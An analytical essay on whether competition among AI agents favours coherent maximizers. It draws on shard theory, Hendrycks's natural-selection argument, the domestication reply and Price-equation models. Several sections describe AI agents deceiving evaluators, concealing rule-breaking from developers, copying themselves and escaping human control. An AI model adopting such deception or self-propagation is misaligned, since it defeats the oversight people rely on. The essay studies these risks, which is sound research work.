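# Does competition among AI agents select for coherent maximizers?

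## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from someone and carries out a series of actions toward it. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. Some AI risk researchers argue that competition will determine what kind of agent survives, whatever any single developer intends. They expect firms and armies to keep and copy the agents that win, and think agents may eventually copy themselves. They also expect the winners to be mostly agents that pursue a goal consistently and without restraint. The extreme case is a coherent maximizer, an agent whose choices in all situations serve one consistent set of preferences as far as possible.

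The claim matters because training may well produce agents that are not coherent maximizers. Many researchers expect trained systems to be pluralistic agents, which act on several values or rules without reducing them to one quantity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) points out that a thoroughgoing maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over its goal, potentially all resources, while a system that merely tends to bring an outcome about need not take every opportunity to do so. If competition turns populations of these milder agents into populations of maximizers, then the fact that training produced milder agents is only temporarily reassuring.

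### How training could produce contextual values

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an agent attempt a task, scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusts the agent's parameters to strengthen the computations that led to a high score. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based shard theory, their account of values, on this process. According to the summary in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, human values are influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. Each of these influences is called a shard. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. On the podcast AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel because it shapes the agent's values without becoming the thing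 the agent values.

Suppose an AI purchasing assistant is trained on three tasks. It is scored on price when it orders office supplies, on missed clauses when it reviews contracts, and on customer satisfaction when it settles complaints about late parcels. It would probably become frugal with supplies, cautious with contracts and generous with customers. These are contextual values, which are motivations that influence decisions in some situations and not in others, with no single ranking behind them. Training never required the assistant to weigh savings on supplies against customer goodwill, so it has no set rate for trading one for the other.

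This can make the assistant do worse by both of its own values. Suppose the warehouse is low on shipping labels and express delivery costs $12 extra. The frugal shard is active, so the assistant declines to pay. The labels run out, parcels leave late, and the generous shard then hands out $400 in vouchers. Paying the $12 would have left the company with more money and happier customers.

A coherent maximizer with the same job would put everything on one scale. The usual formal version maximizes expected utility, the average of the values an agent assigns to outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

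$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ its value to the agent. Suppose $U$ is company profit. If the labels have a 30% chance of running out, skipping express delivery costs an expected $120, so the maximizer pays the $12 for it. It also drops the assistant's more likeable habits. It signs a contract unread when a careful review would forfeit a $50 discount and a bad clause has a 1% chance of costing $2,000, because the expected loss is only $20. It refuses to give a $40 voucher that would raise the chance of keeping a $300 customer by ten percentage points, because the expected gain is only $30.

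A purchasing maximizer would also have a reason to look beyond the three jobs and seek a larger budget and wider authority. Grace illustrates this with a thermostat that grows steadily more capable. An early version adjusts the heat, a later one works the windows, and a far more capable one upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to hold a room at 68 degrees. Grace notes that no physical system reaches the far end of this scale, since exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, and that a system made of many "if X, then Y" reflexes could do useful work with no tendency to move along it.

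Pope uses the example of a person who hides the Oreos to argue that contextual values are not just a utility function with noise. An agent with one fixed value for cookies and another for fitness would weigh the two and have no reason to hide anything from itself. Shards explain the behavior, because the influences active during calm reflection lead the person to avoid those that seeing an Oreo would trigger. The contrast needs a careful definition, though, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* therefore reserves the term "strong coherence" for a system whose decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. This is the definition worth debating, because a system can fail to meet it.

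Whether training yields contextual values is partly an empirical question. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, cite a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating its scoring system when writing code but behaved well in chat. This one example shows that the pattern can occur but is little evidence of how common it is. Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect broader motivations. Separate habits for separate tasks work badly on unfamiliar ones, so each new training environment strengthens whatever general motivation works across many environments. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then a separate narrow motivation for each kind would score well.

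### The argument in premises

Selection here means change in a population that happens because some heritable variants survive or spread more than others. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it gains copies or stays in use.

1. AI agents vary in how single-mindedly they pursue their goals.
2. The variation passes on, because developers make new agents by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones.
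3. More single-minded agents gain more resources, or more copies, than less single-minded ones.
4. Nothing stronger opposes this advantage.
5. So single-minded agents come to dominate.

The fullest published version of a related argument is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which starts from the standard conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in fitness). Few people dispute premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is contested, partly because "single-minded" can mean several things. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument depends on it just as much. The main objection in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, is that people with foresight do much of the choosing and might select for docility.

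The claim also depends on how fast selection works. Grace observes that any pressure toward goal-directedness has finite strength, and that nobody can infer disaster by a given date from its direction alone. If single-minded agents start as 1% of a population and their number grows by 5% relative to the rest in each round, they reach half the population after about 94 rounds. That takes under two years if firms replace their agents weekly, and most of a century if they do so yearly. If regulators or customers cancel the advantage after ten rounds, the population barely changes.

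The argument comes in three versions, which differ in who selects the agents. In the market version, firms keep the agents that earn most. Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their agents not to break the law and a less responsible rival that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law." The rival's agent can do everything the others can and a few things more, so it earns more whenever one of those extra options is profitable.

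In the military version, states take the place of firms and defeat takes the place of bankruptcy. A government that makes its systems wait for human approval, or forbids them certain tactics, fears losing to one that does not. Each side may then loosen its rules, although both would prefer that neither did.

In the evolutionary version, agents that copy themselves, or lead people to copy them, become more common even if no buyer or general prefers them. Joe Carlsmith's extreme case, in the July 2025 talk *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, is a "locust-like" value system that exists only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

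### Selection, training and self-revision

Selection is only one way a population of agents can become more single-minded, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish it from the others. After the problem with the labels, the purchasing assistant's developer could retrain it with a reward for total cost, which would change this one agent. The assistant could instead revise itself by writing a standing note to check whether a saving on supplies will delay customers. Or the company could cancel its license and rent a competitor's product. Only this last case is selection among agents, because it changes which agent the company uses without changing any agent.

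The word "selection" can be confusing here, because Mallen and Shlegeris use it for reinforcement learning itself, in which patterns of computation inside one AI gain or lose influence according to the behavior they cause. Their model concerns what training puts into an agent. They conclude that because training, evaluation and deployment cover a finite range of situations, developers under competitive pressure need agents that behave coherently within that range, but not necessarily everywhere. Selection by customers has the same limit, since customers can only drop an agent for failures that actually occur.

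Self-revision may matter more than either. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model's account of motivation omits reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of what AIs end up wanting. If so, agents could become more consistent even without competition.

How far they would go is disputed. Pope once expected shards to strike every mutually beneficial bargain, which would leave an agent close to an expected utility maximizer. He now thinks this would take too much computation, because the agent would have to predict every context it will meet to weigh its shards correctly. A reply beneath *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that an agent will resolve conflicts among the things it currently cares about but won't become a global maximizer, because that would mean changing itself against its existing preferences. Another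 commenter objects that such an agent could still build a maximizer without changing itself. That objection seems right as far as it goes. It also describes another route to a maximizer, construction, which doesn't require selection either.

An agent's attempt to repair its preferences can also fail. In Grace's example, a creature prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and becomes indifferent between them. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent among bananas, oranges and pears, and prefers pears to apples. So a population of self-repairing agents need not converge on maximizers, even if each repair aims at consistency.

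### Four traits under one word

"Single-minded" in premise 3 covers at least four traits, and an agent can have any one of them without the others, as four variants of the purchasing assistant show.

An agent is consistent if its choices do not defeat one another by its own preferences. For example, an assistant might rank every option sensibly, keep spending under an annual ceiling, answer every complaint within a day, and then stop working, without ever lying to a supplier or trying to spread. It would be fully consistent, since an agent can rank every dishonest plan below every honest one without contradicting itself. The well-known "money pump" worry, that others can drain an inconsistent agent of its money through a series of trades, applies only to consistency.

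Relentlessness means putting all available resources into a goal and never reaching a point of having enough. An assistant might hunt for discounts day and night, cancel last week's bulk order at a penalty to chase a better price, and cancel again the week after. It is relentless and badly inconsistent, yet it obeys every rule and doesn't try to copy itself. Strong selection does not always produce relentlessness. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the analogy of hunger, which ancestral pressures made a strong drive in humans but which a modern person can satisfy fairly cheaply. Time horizon also matters. Grace notes that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game should not use up their time gathering resources to play better chess.

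A side constraint is a rule the agent keeps even when breaking it would advance its goal. An assistant without side constraints need not be driven or consistent. It might forge a manager's approval whenever the form is tedious, then do nothing for hours and contradict its own priorities. Hendrycks is right that an agent without side constraints has more options, but more options raise its fitness only if nobody avoids it for having them. Grace remarks, on what she calls minor and anecdotal evidence, that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

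Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads the agent or its copies at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no plan and doesn't rank outcomes. A muddled AI assistant that keeps its promises and does only what its employer asks would also be selfish in this sense if companies found it so pleasant to deal with that they installed it everywhere and laid off their purchasing clerks.

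*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly. Its examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of what a human is. By that standard, many successful labor-saving products are selfish. This makes it easier to show that markets select for selfishness, but it also makes the finding less alarming, because selfishness in this sense doesn't imply ruthless planning.

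The familiar AI that turns the world into paperclips is relentless and consistent, has no side constraints, and spreads at everyone's expense. The combination makes it frightening, but competition won't necessarily produce all of these traits together. A study in which traders with circular preferences go broke is evidence about consistency, but it gives no reason to expect the survivors to lie. A model that lies to keep a contract has a weak side constraint, but it may also be inconsistent. A market can even favor one of these traits while working against another. The company that dropped its assistant over the shipping labels would also drop one that forged signatures, so it would be selecting for both consistency and side constraints.

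## The Darwinian argument and the reply that AI is domesticated

The evolutionary version of the argument needs only a population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals differ in form or behavior (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in the features that affect those rates (heredity). None of the conditions requires genes, and *The Selfish Machine* notes that Darwin applied natural selection to languages.

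### Hendrycks's case that AI will evolve

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Early browsers differed in their features, users moved to the better ones, and rivals copied what worked. Chrome gained extensions and a pop-up blocker. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and unsafe, and Microsoft eventually built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

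He expects AI agents to meet Lewontin's conditions just as easily. Companies, armies and private users will want different agents, so the agents will vary. Heredity doesn't require exact copying, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier architectures and data. Cheaper or more accurate agents will get more use, so fitness will differ.

The argument so far is that competition selects AI for usefulness, but Hendrycks worries that other traits also make an AI more likely to be copied. An agent that only appears useful may win the same contracts as one that is useful. An agent that handles so much of a company's daily work that removing it would disrupt the business will outlast one that is easy to switch off. And an agent with weak side constraints has more options than one with strong ones, as in his example of the firm whose only constraint on its agent is not to get caught.

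The point about options has a simple mathematical core. If a constrained agent chooses from a set of actions $A$, and an unconstrained agent chooses from a larger set $B$ that contains $A$, then

$$\max_{b \in B} V(b) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} V(a)$$

where $V$ is the payoff of an action. Nobody can quarrel with the inequality. But it compares the best actions available, so it favors the unconstrained agent only if that agent can find them. Suppose forging a signature saves a company $50 and costs it $5,000 if anyone notices. Forgery then pays only when the chance of discovery is below 1%. An agent that can't tell a 0.5% risk from a 3% risk may well earn more by never forging anything. The inequality also assumes that customers and rivals treat the two agents alike, and they have an obvious reason not to.

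Evolution can favor helping others in several ways, and Hendrycks considers whether these would protect people. Reciprocity, where one animal helps another that will return the favor, works only while both have something to offer, and he thinks highly capable AI systems would eventually get little from humans. Kin selection favors helping relatives because they share many genes, and AI agents would have far more in common with one another than with us. So he expects these mechanisms to make AI systems cooperate among themselves, possibly at our expense. He puts more hope in institutions and in deliberate measures, such as training an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions.

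### The Price equation

An equation due to George Price describes how fast a trait spreads and what can stop it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for populations that change in discrete generations. In slightly different notation it reads

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \operatorname{E}\!\left[\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right]$$

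Here $z$ measures the trait, $w$ is an agent's fitness (how many copies it has in the next generation), a bar marks a population average, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The expectation is the transmission term, which measures changes in the trait during copying.

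Take a population in which half the agents have a side constraint and grow by a factor of 1.2 a generation. The other half lack it and grow by 1.3. Let $z$ be 1 for an unconstrained agent and 0 for a constrained one, so that its average is the unconstrained share $p$. If copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero, and

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(1.3-1.2)}{\bar w} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{1.25} = 0.02$$

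The unconstrained share rises from 50% to 52% in one generation. The ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2 each generation, so after ten generations it is about 2.23 to 1, and the unconstrained share is 69%. After 58 generations that share passes 99%. The constrained agents are still multiplying, but they become a negligible part of the population.

Now let developers inspect each new generation and restore the constraint in a fraction $r$ of the unconstrained copies. The transmission term is no longer zero, and the next generation's share is

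$$p' = \frac{1.3\,(1-r)\,p}{1.2 + 0.1\,p}$$

With $r$ at 5% and an even split to begin with, selection adds 2 percentage points in the first generation and correction removes 2.6, so the share slips to 49.4%. It stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

$$p^* = 1 - 13r$$

Correcting 2% of unconstrained copies leaves them at 74% of the population, and correcting 5% leaves them at 35%. Correcting more than 1/13 of them, or about 7.7%, eliminates them.

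The threshold is the growth advantage divided by the unconstrained growth factor, here 0.1/1.3. If the unconstrained agents grew by a factor of 1.4, developers would have to correct more than 14% of them. If they grew by a factor of 2.4, twice the constrained factor, the threshold would be 50%. So the share that developers must correct is small only when the growth advantage is small.

The threshold is also 7.7% for withdrawing unconstrained agents from use, but below it the unconstrained type eventually takes over completely, because withdrawal slows its growth without adding constrained agents. Correction prevents a complete takeover even below the threshold because it turns unconstrained agents into constrained ones.

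Errors can also remove the constraint. If fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) removes it from 1% of constrained copies each generation, unconstrained agents never disappear, and even correcting 20% of them leaves about 7% of the population unconstrained. That share is acceptable if an unconstrained agent is a nuisance, but less so if one of them can cause a disaster.

These growth rates are invented and constant, whereas real ones would vary, particularly when all copies of an agent face the same shocks. The arithmetic still helps locate the disagreement. Hendrycks thinks that unconstrained agents have the growth advantage and that human control over copying will weaken. His critics reply that people set both the growth rates and $r$, and may set them so that constrained agents win.

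### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a minimal definition that many weakly Darwinian processes also satisfy. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A textbook case of natural selection scores high on most of them. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, because they reproduce but don't mutate.

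On this view, AI is fairly far from the textbook case of natural selection. Variation in organisms comes mostly from small copying errors, whereas in AI it may come mostly from engineers, who can predict some of the effects of a change and can replace a whole design at once. Organisms also inherit mainly from their parents, while AI developers constantly borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

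I think the reply that AIs borrow traits is weaker than the reply that their design is directed, because the Price equation applies to traits however they are passed on.

If one firm finds that a "don't get caught" instruction raises profits and its rivals copy it into their own agents, the instruction spreads faster than any single model could. The more serious objection to the Darwinian argument is that engineers design agents deliberately, so they can remove a trait as well as add one.

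Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to domestication. If a farmer breeds only docile cattle, competition is harsh because aggressive animals leave no calves, but the winners are docile. People can select AI systems for obedience and non-aggression in the same way. The genes of docile cattle are "selfish" in the biologists' sense that they spread, but that is no reason to expect the cattle themselves to be selfish.

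The reply that AI is domesticated is hardest to defend in a market, where no single breeder controls which agents spread. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky technologies, and conclude that ruthless commercial competition need not produce the dispositions that blind selection does. Aviation fits their argument well, because passengers and regulators notice crashes and airlines suffer for them. Hendrycks's example of Volkswagen fits it poorly. The company installed software that lowered a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Buyers knew what they wanted in a car, but sparing other people from pollution was not a high priority. Likewise, many firms may each choose an AI agent carefully without anyone choosing the population of agents that results.

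Concealment makes this worse. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that societies have punished predatory behavior for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because predatory people often restrain themselves when they expect punishment. In the worked example, suppose developers correct 20% of the agents that break rules openly but only 1% of those that break them discreetly. This selects for discretion, so the open rule-breakers die out and the discreet ones settle at 87% of the population.

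### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction based on who controls copying. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and decide which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread according to their own success in an open environment, and human control erodes. The researchers argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

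The Darwinian argument draws partly on decades of digital evolution experiments, in which populations of programs copy themselves and change inside a computer. These experiments are good evidence that parasites and cheats can evolve without intelligence or bad intentions. They are weaker evidence about how closely commercial AI resembles those conditions, because the experimental programs don't have to be useful to anyone.

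Boudry accepts the distinction and thinks it resembles his own. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that evolution by some form of selection doesn't by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, and that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich had already agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision. So in his commentary on the PNAS paper, Boudry mainly objected that it overstated how near the danger is.

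In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while humans remain in charge. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behavior, and behavior during tests reveals little about rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without such a failure. A developer could copy it in good faith, and customers running millions of tasks would then encounter the failure. This makes domestication less reassuring, but it doesn't imply any trend toward selfishness, because breeders who can't see a flaw will select for it only if it comes with something they like.

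The reply also describes how one scenario could lead to the other. Deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which could help it gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry had suggested that deception could come from training rather than evolution, but it would provide this leverage either way. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without being explicitly told to or by exploiting security flaws. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability. An ecosystem would also need copies that stay running, obtain computing power and pass on differences that affect their spread.

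Müller and colleagues base part of their reply on precaution. They think regulators should act on the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, which includes the possible collapse of human society. Boudry could accept this policy and keep his own estimate, because the policy concerns what to do when nobody knows the odds.

A letter to the same journal shows how blurred the line is in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist and pass on, and whether something varies them. They would also look for selection pressures and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. A company might, for example, let its purchasing assistant rewrite its own instructions every night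 and keep whichever version saved the most money. This setup has heredity, variation and selection, even though the assistant has never copied itself. The company is formally the breeder, but if nobody reads the instructions, its only control is to select for savings.

Rana and Singh therefore propose records of each system's ancestry, a ban on agents that acquire cloud resources by themselves, and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want absolute and complete central human control over AI reproduction, according to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In the worked example, developers needed to correct only 7.7% of unconstrained copies, assuming that they could recognize the copies and that the growth advantage stayed small. Complete control looks excessive under those assumptions, but developers could not correct an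 agent that copied itself beyond their reach.

### AI systems that design their successors

Domestication depends on people controlling both which new variants appear and which of them reproduce. Harris examines what happens if people control only the second. In his model, each AI program designs its descendants, and humans set its fitness by deciding how much computing power it gets to produce them. He represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree because a program may differ greatly from its parent and is very unlikely to reappear later.

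Harris shows that fitness need not rise even if humans keep giving more resources to better programs. If every program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because there is no variation, and the transmission term is negative in every generation.

The long-run success of a program depends on what he calls its lineage exponent, which is roughly the average growth factor of its line of descendants, compounded over many generations. A program that performs very well itself can have a low lineage exponent. For example, one lineage might grow by a factor of 1.2 in every generation, while another grows by factors of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 as its successors get worse. The second lineage is ahead for three generations, but after the fourth it has multiplied by 1.5 and the first by about 2.07. So even if a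 human always rewards current performance, the programs that remain after enough generations may descend from one that was never the best performer but was good at designing others.

Harris then looks for conditions that make fitness rise, and calls the one that works η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further copies of itself. This is a little like a developer never deleting an old model. If there is also an upper limit on reachable fitness, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. A weaker condition, that every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, guarantees much less. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the guaranteed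 long-run average growth factor is 0.2, which means the population could shrink rapidly.

Convergence is good only if fitness matches what people want. Suppose a program's fitness is its genuine capability plus its ability to deceive its human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Harris proves that under η-locking with bounded fitness, both traits converge to their maximum. If capability can add at most 1.0 and deception at most 0.3, the highest reachable fitness is 1.3, which requires the maximum of both. The most capable honest programs would reach only 1.0, so equally capable programs that also deceive would outcompete them.

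The proof assumes that deception has no drawbacks for a program. If lying took effort that would otherwise go into capability, or if evaluators cut off programs they caught lying, the fittest program might be less deceptive or entirely honest. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on well-defined computational tasks, rather than human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favor deceiving human evaluators. The suggestion is sensible for code that either runs or doesn't, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that handles complaints, because the company cares mostly about the customer's judgment.

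Harris also notes that if a single program of zero fitness could cause a catastrophe, expected human welfare might be terrible even as almost the whole population approaches maximum fitness. His model omits much that Boudry and Friederich think matters. Its programs can't communicate, merge their code or borrow from other lineages, and they don't adjust to what humans do. The theorem on deception is therefore best read as a warning about a particular way of rewarding AI systems, not a forecast of how common that way will be.

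### Which traits the argument reaches

Most of this literature concerns selfishness in Hendrycks's broad sense. Selection favors such selfishness almost by definition, because a variant that gains copies usually does so by displacing another. Whether the winning variants will also lie, seize power or resist shutdown depends on who copies them.

The argument also applies to side constraints, through Hendrycks's point about options and Harris's result on deception. It holds there only if unconstrained agents grow faster even after customers, courts and developers have responded to them. The Price equation takes the growth rates as given, so if the rates were swapped, constrained agents would take over at the same speed. Some researchers have begun to test whether unconstrained agents do grow faster, using simulated markets of language models.

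Relentlessness and consistency get much less support. Hendrycks comes closest with an idea he calls fitness convergence. If AI agents could edit their own values, some might choose to value their own spread above everything else, and they would outcompete agents that kept any other value. The result would be an agent with one consistent goal that it never finishes pursuing, which is nearly a coherent maximizer. This requires agents that can work out what increases their spread, and an environment where openly pursuing that goal doesn't get them removed. Under a breeder, an agent that cared only about copying itself would have to hide this and do useful work. While it did, it might behave much like an agent that liked the work.

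Animal evolution is evidence against the idea that competition selects for coherent maximizers. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes how natural selection equipped animals with "vicarious selectors", internal signals that stand in for survival and reproduction. An animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, without calculating how many descendants it can expect. Billions of years of selection have produced hunger, fear, affection and disgust, which take effect in different situations and look much more like contextual values than a single utility function. Hendrycks could fairly answer that a squirrel can't reason about fitness or rewrite its own motives, but a future AI might do both.

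Heylighen shares Grace's view that exact maximization is computationally intractable, and concludes that a single-minded maximizer is impossible outside narrow settings. Even a consumer choosing a product by 24 criteria has no exact score for elegance or safety, and no fixed weights for adding the scores up. This rules out perfect maximization, but an agent could still approximate it better than its rivals do, and success in competition depends only on how an agent performs relative to its rivals.

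He also argues that current language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own toward self-preservation or dominance. If he is right, selection for usefulness has so far produced agents that serve other people's ends, much as the domestication argument would predict. But such an agent may still pursue a goal relentlessly if its instructions call for it, as when a firm tells its assistant to cut costs without limit.

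The Darwinian argument is weakest when applied to consistency. People can adopt an agent that contradicts itself because they like it, and abandon a perfectly consistent one because it is expensive. To show with the Price equation that selection favors consistency, someone has to show that agents with inconsistent preferences lose resources or copies because of the inconsistency.

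## Whether inconsistent agents lose resources to consistent ones

The usual reason to expect inconsistent agents to lose resources is the money pump. Suppose the purchasing assistant prefers carrier A to carrier B because A is faster, B to C because B is cheaper, and C to A because C's staff are easier to deal with. It has a contract with C. A broker offers to move it to B, then to A, then back to C, for $5 each time. The assistant prefers each new contract to the one it has, so it accepts every offer and ends up with its original contract and $15 less.

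Values that shift with context can have the same effect. Suppose an agent values a red ball at 15 tokens on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. A trader sells it a ball for 14 on Tuesday and buys it back for 11 on Wednesday. The agent gains one token on each trade by that day's valuation, but it loses 3 tokens a week. A rival that valued red balls at 12 all week would refuse both trades. If many agents compete for tokens, those with steady values should therefore hold a growing share.

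### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, responds to an objection from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who points out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted some time in Paris. Likewise, the agent with the red ball may want one on Tuesdays, in which case the trader is renting it a ball for 3 tokens. Shah argues that since consistency rules out no behavior, a proof that advanced AI will be consistent can't show that it will be dangerous.

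Grace replies that consistency can make a behavior less likely without ruling it out, and that whether an agent is consistent depends on what it actually prefers, which an observer can't tell from its actions. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the argument ends.

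Her more realistic case is an assistant that agrees to a $5 weekly gym membership for its user, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for coming only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than the plain membership, and the user can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function would justify these choices. But if the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

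Grace names three ways this kind of waste could make agents more consistent. The agent may revise its own preferences, the design or selection process that produces it may make it more consistent, or consistent agents may have an advantage in competition. She works out only the first, and writes that she expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through. The claim about competition depends mainly on the third, though the second also involves selection, as when developers discard designs that perform badly.

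She also concedes that an agent whose values differ by day is not inconsistent and faces no obvious internal pressure to change. Its makers might still want to change it. If the agent buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, and its owner would never pay $13 for one, the two together have done worse than they could have.

Competition also affects this agent, but for a reason that has little to do with consistency. It loses 3 tokens a week whether its preference for Tuesdays is confused or settled, and an agent that gave 3 tokens a week to charity would fall behind just as fast. Success in a contest for tokens depends on how many an agent keeps and reinvests, so competition works against every preference that uses up tokens, including consistent ones. This is closer to selecting for relentless accumulation than for coherence. Grace makes a related point when she suggests that competition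 probably favors coherence in how agents value the resources they need to survive.

### When a loss becomes selection

A weekly loss of 3 tokens changes the makeup of a population only if someone is there to collect the tokens, the loss is large compared with other differences between the agents, and the losing agent can't easily stop it.

The trader profits only if it knows the agent's schedule, deals with it on both days, and has no competitors. If several traders know about Tuesdays, they will undercut one another. If this brings the price of a red ball to 12 all week, the agent can buy one on Tuesday and sell it on Wednesday without losing money. So competition among traders can protect an agent that a single well-informed trader would drain of money.

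An inconsistent agent can also waste resources without anyone exploiting it. The purchasing assistant saved $12 on express delivery and then gave away $400 in vouchers, and nobody collected the money it lost. Grace compares this kind of waste to two drivers who keep taking the wheel from each other to go to different places, and to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different ideas about everything. Such waste supports the third route better than the money pump does, because it doesn't depend on how clever or numerous the traders are.

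The size of the loss matters, and so does how it grows. Suppose a consistent and an inconsistent agent both start with 1,000 tokens and earn 2% a week, and the inconsistent one also loses 3 tokens a week to the trader. After $t$ weeks their holdings are

$$1000 \times 1.02^t \quad\text{and}\quad 850 \times 1.02^t + 150$$

After a year the consistent agent has about 2,800 tokens and the inconsistent one about 2,530. But the inconsistent agent never falls below 85% of its rival's holdings, because a fixed loss matters less as both agents' holdings grow. If the trader can instead sell more balls as the agent gets richer, a loss of 0.3% of its holdings every week leaves the inconsistent agent with 46% of its rival's tokens after five years, and that percentage keeps falling toward zero.

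A small advantage elsewhere can outweigh even a proportional loss. If the inconsistent agent earned 2.4% a week instead of 2%, it would outgrow its rival while still paying the trader.

The agent could also defend itself without changing its values. It could stop dealing with this trader or, if it wants only one ball, refuse to sell for less than it paid, which would end the pump after a single purchase. Full consistency might use more resources than either rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that maximizing expected utility isn't always a good use of limited resources, and cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that behaving like a maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. If checking every decision against a single scale took 5 tokens' worth of computing a week, the agent would lose more by becoming consistent than it loses through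 its inconsistency.

Humans are some evidence that the pressure toward consistency can be weak. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people give answers that fit no single utility function. Grace notes that people are still inconsistent in this way after hundreds of thousands of years. But she cautions that computers have quickly done things that took humans that long, and that other forces may have favored apparent inconsistency in humans, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

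According to a summary by Riley Harris, Bales argues that the wider argument for predicting AI behavior depends on three false claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that people can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. The defenses above are relevant to the second claim, as is a longer dispute about agents that have no preference at all between some of their options.

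### Incomplete preferences

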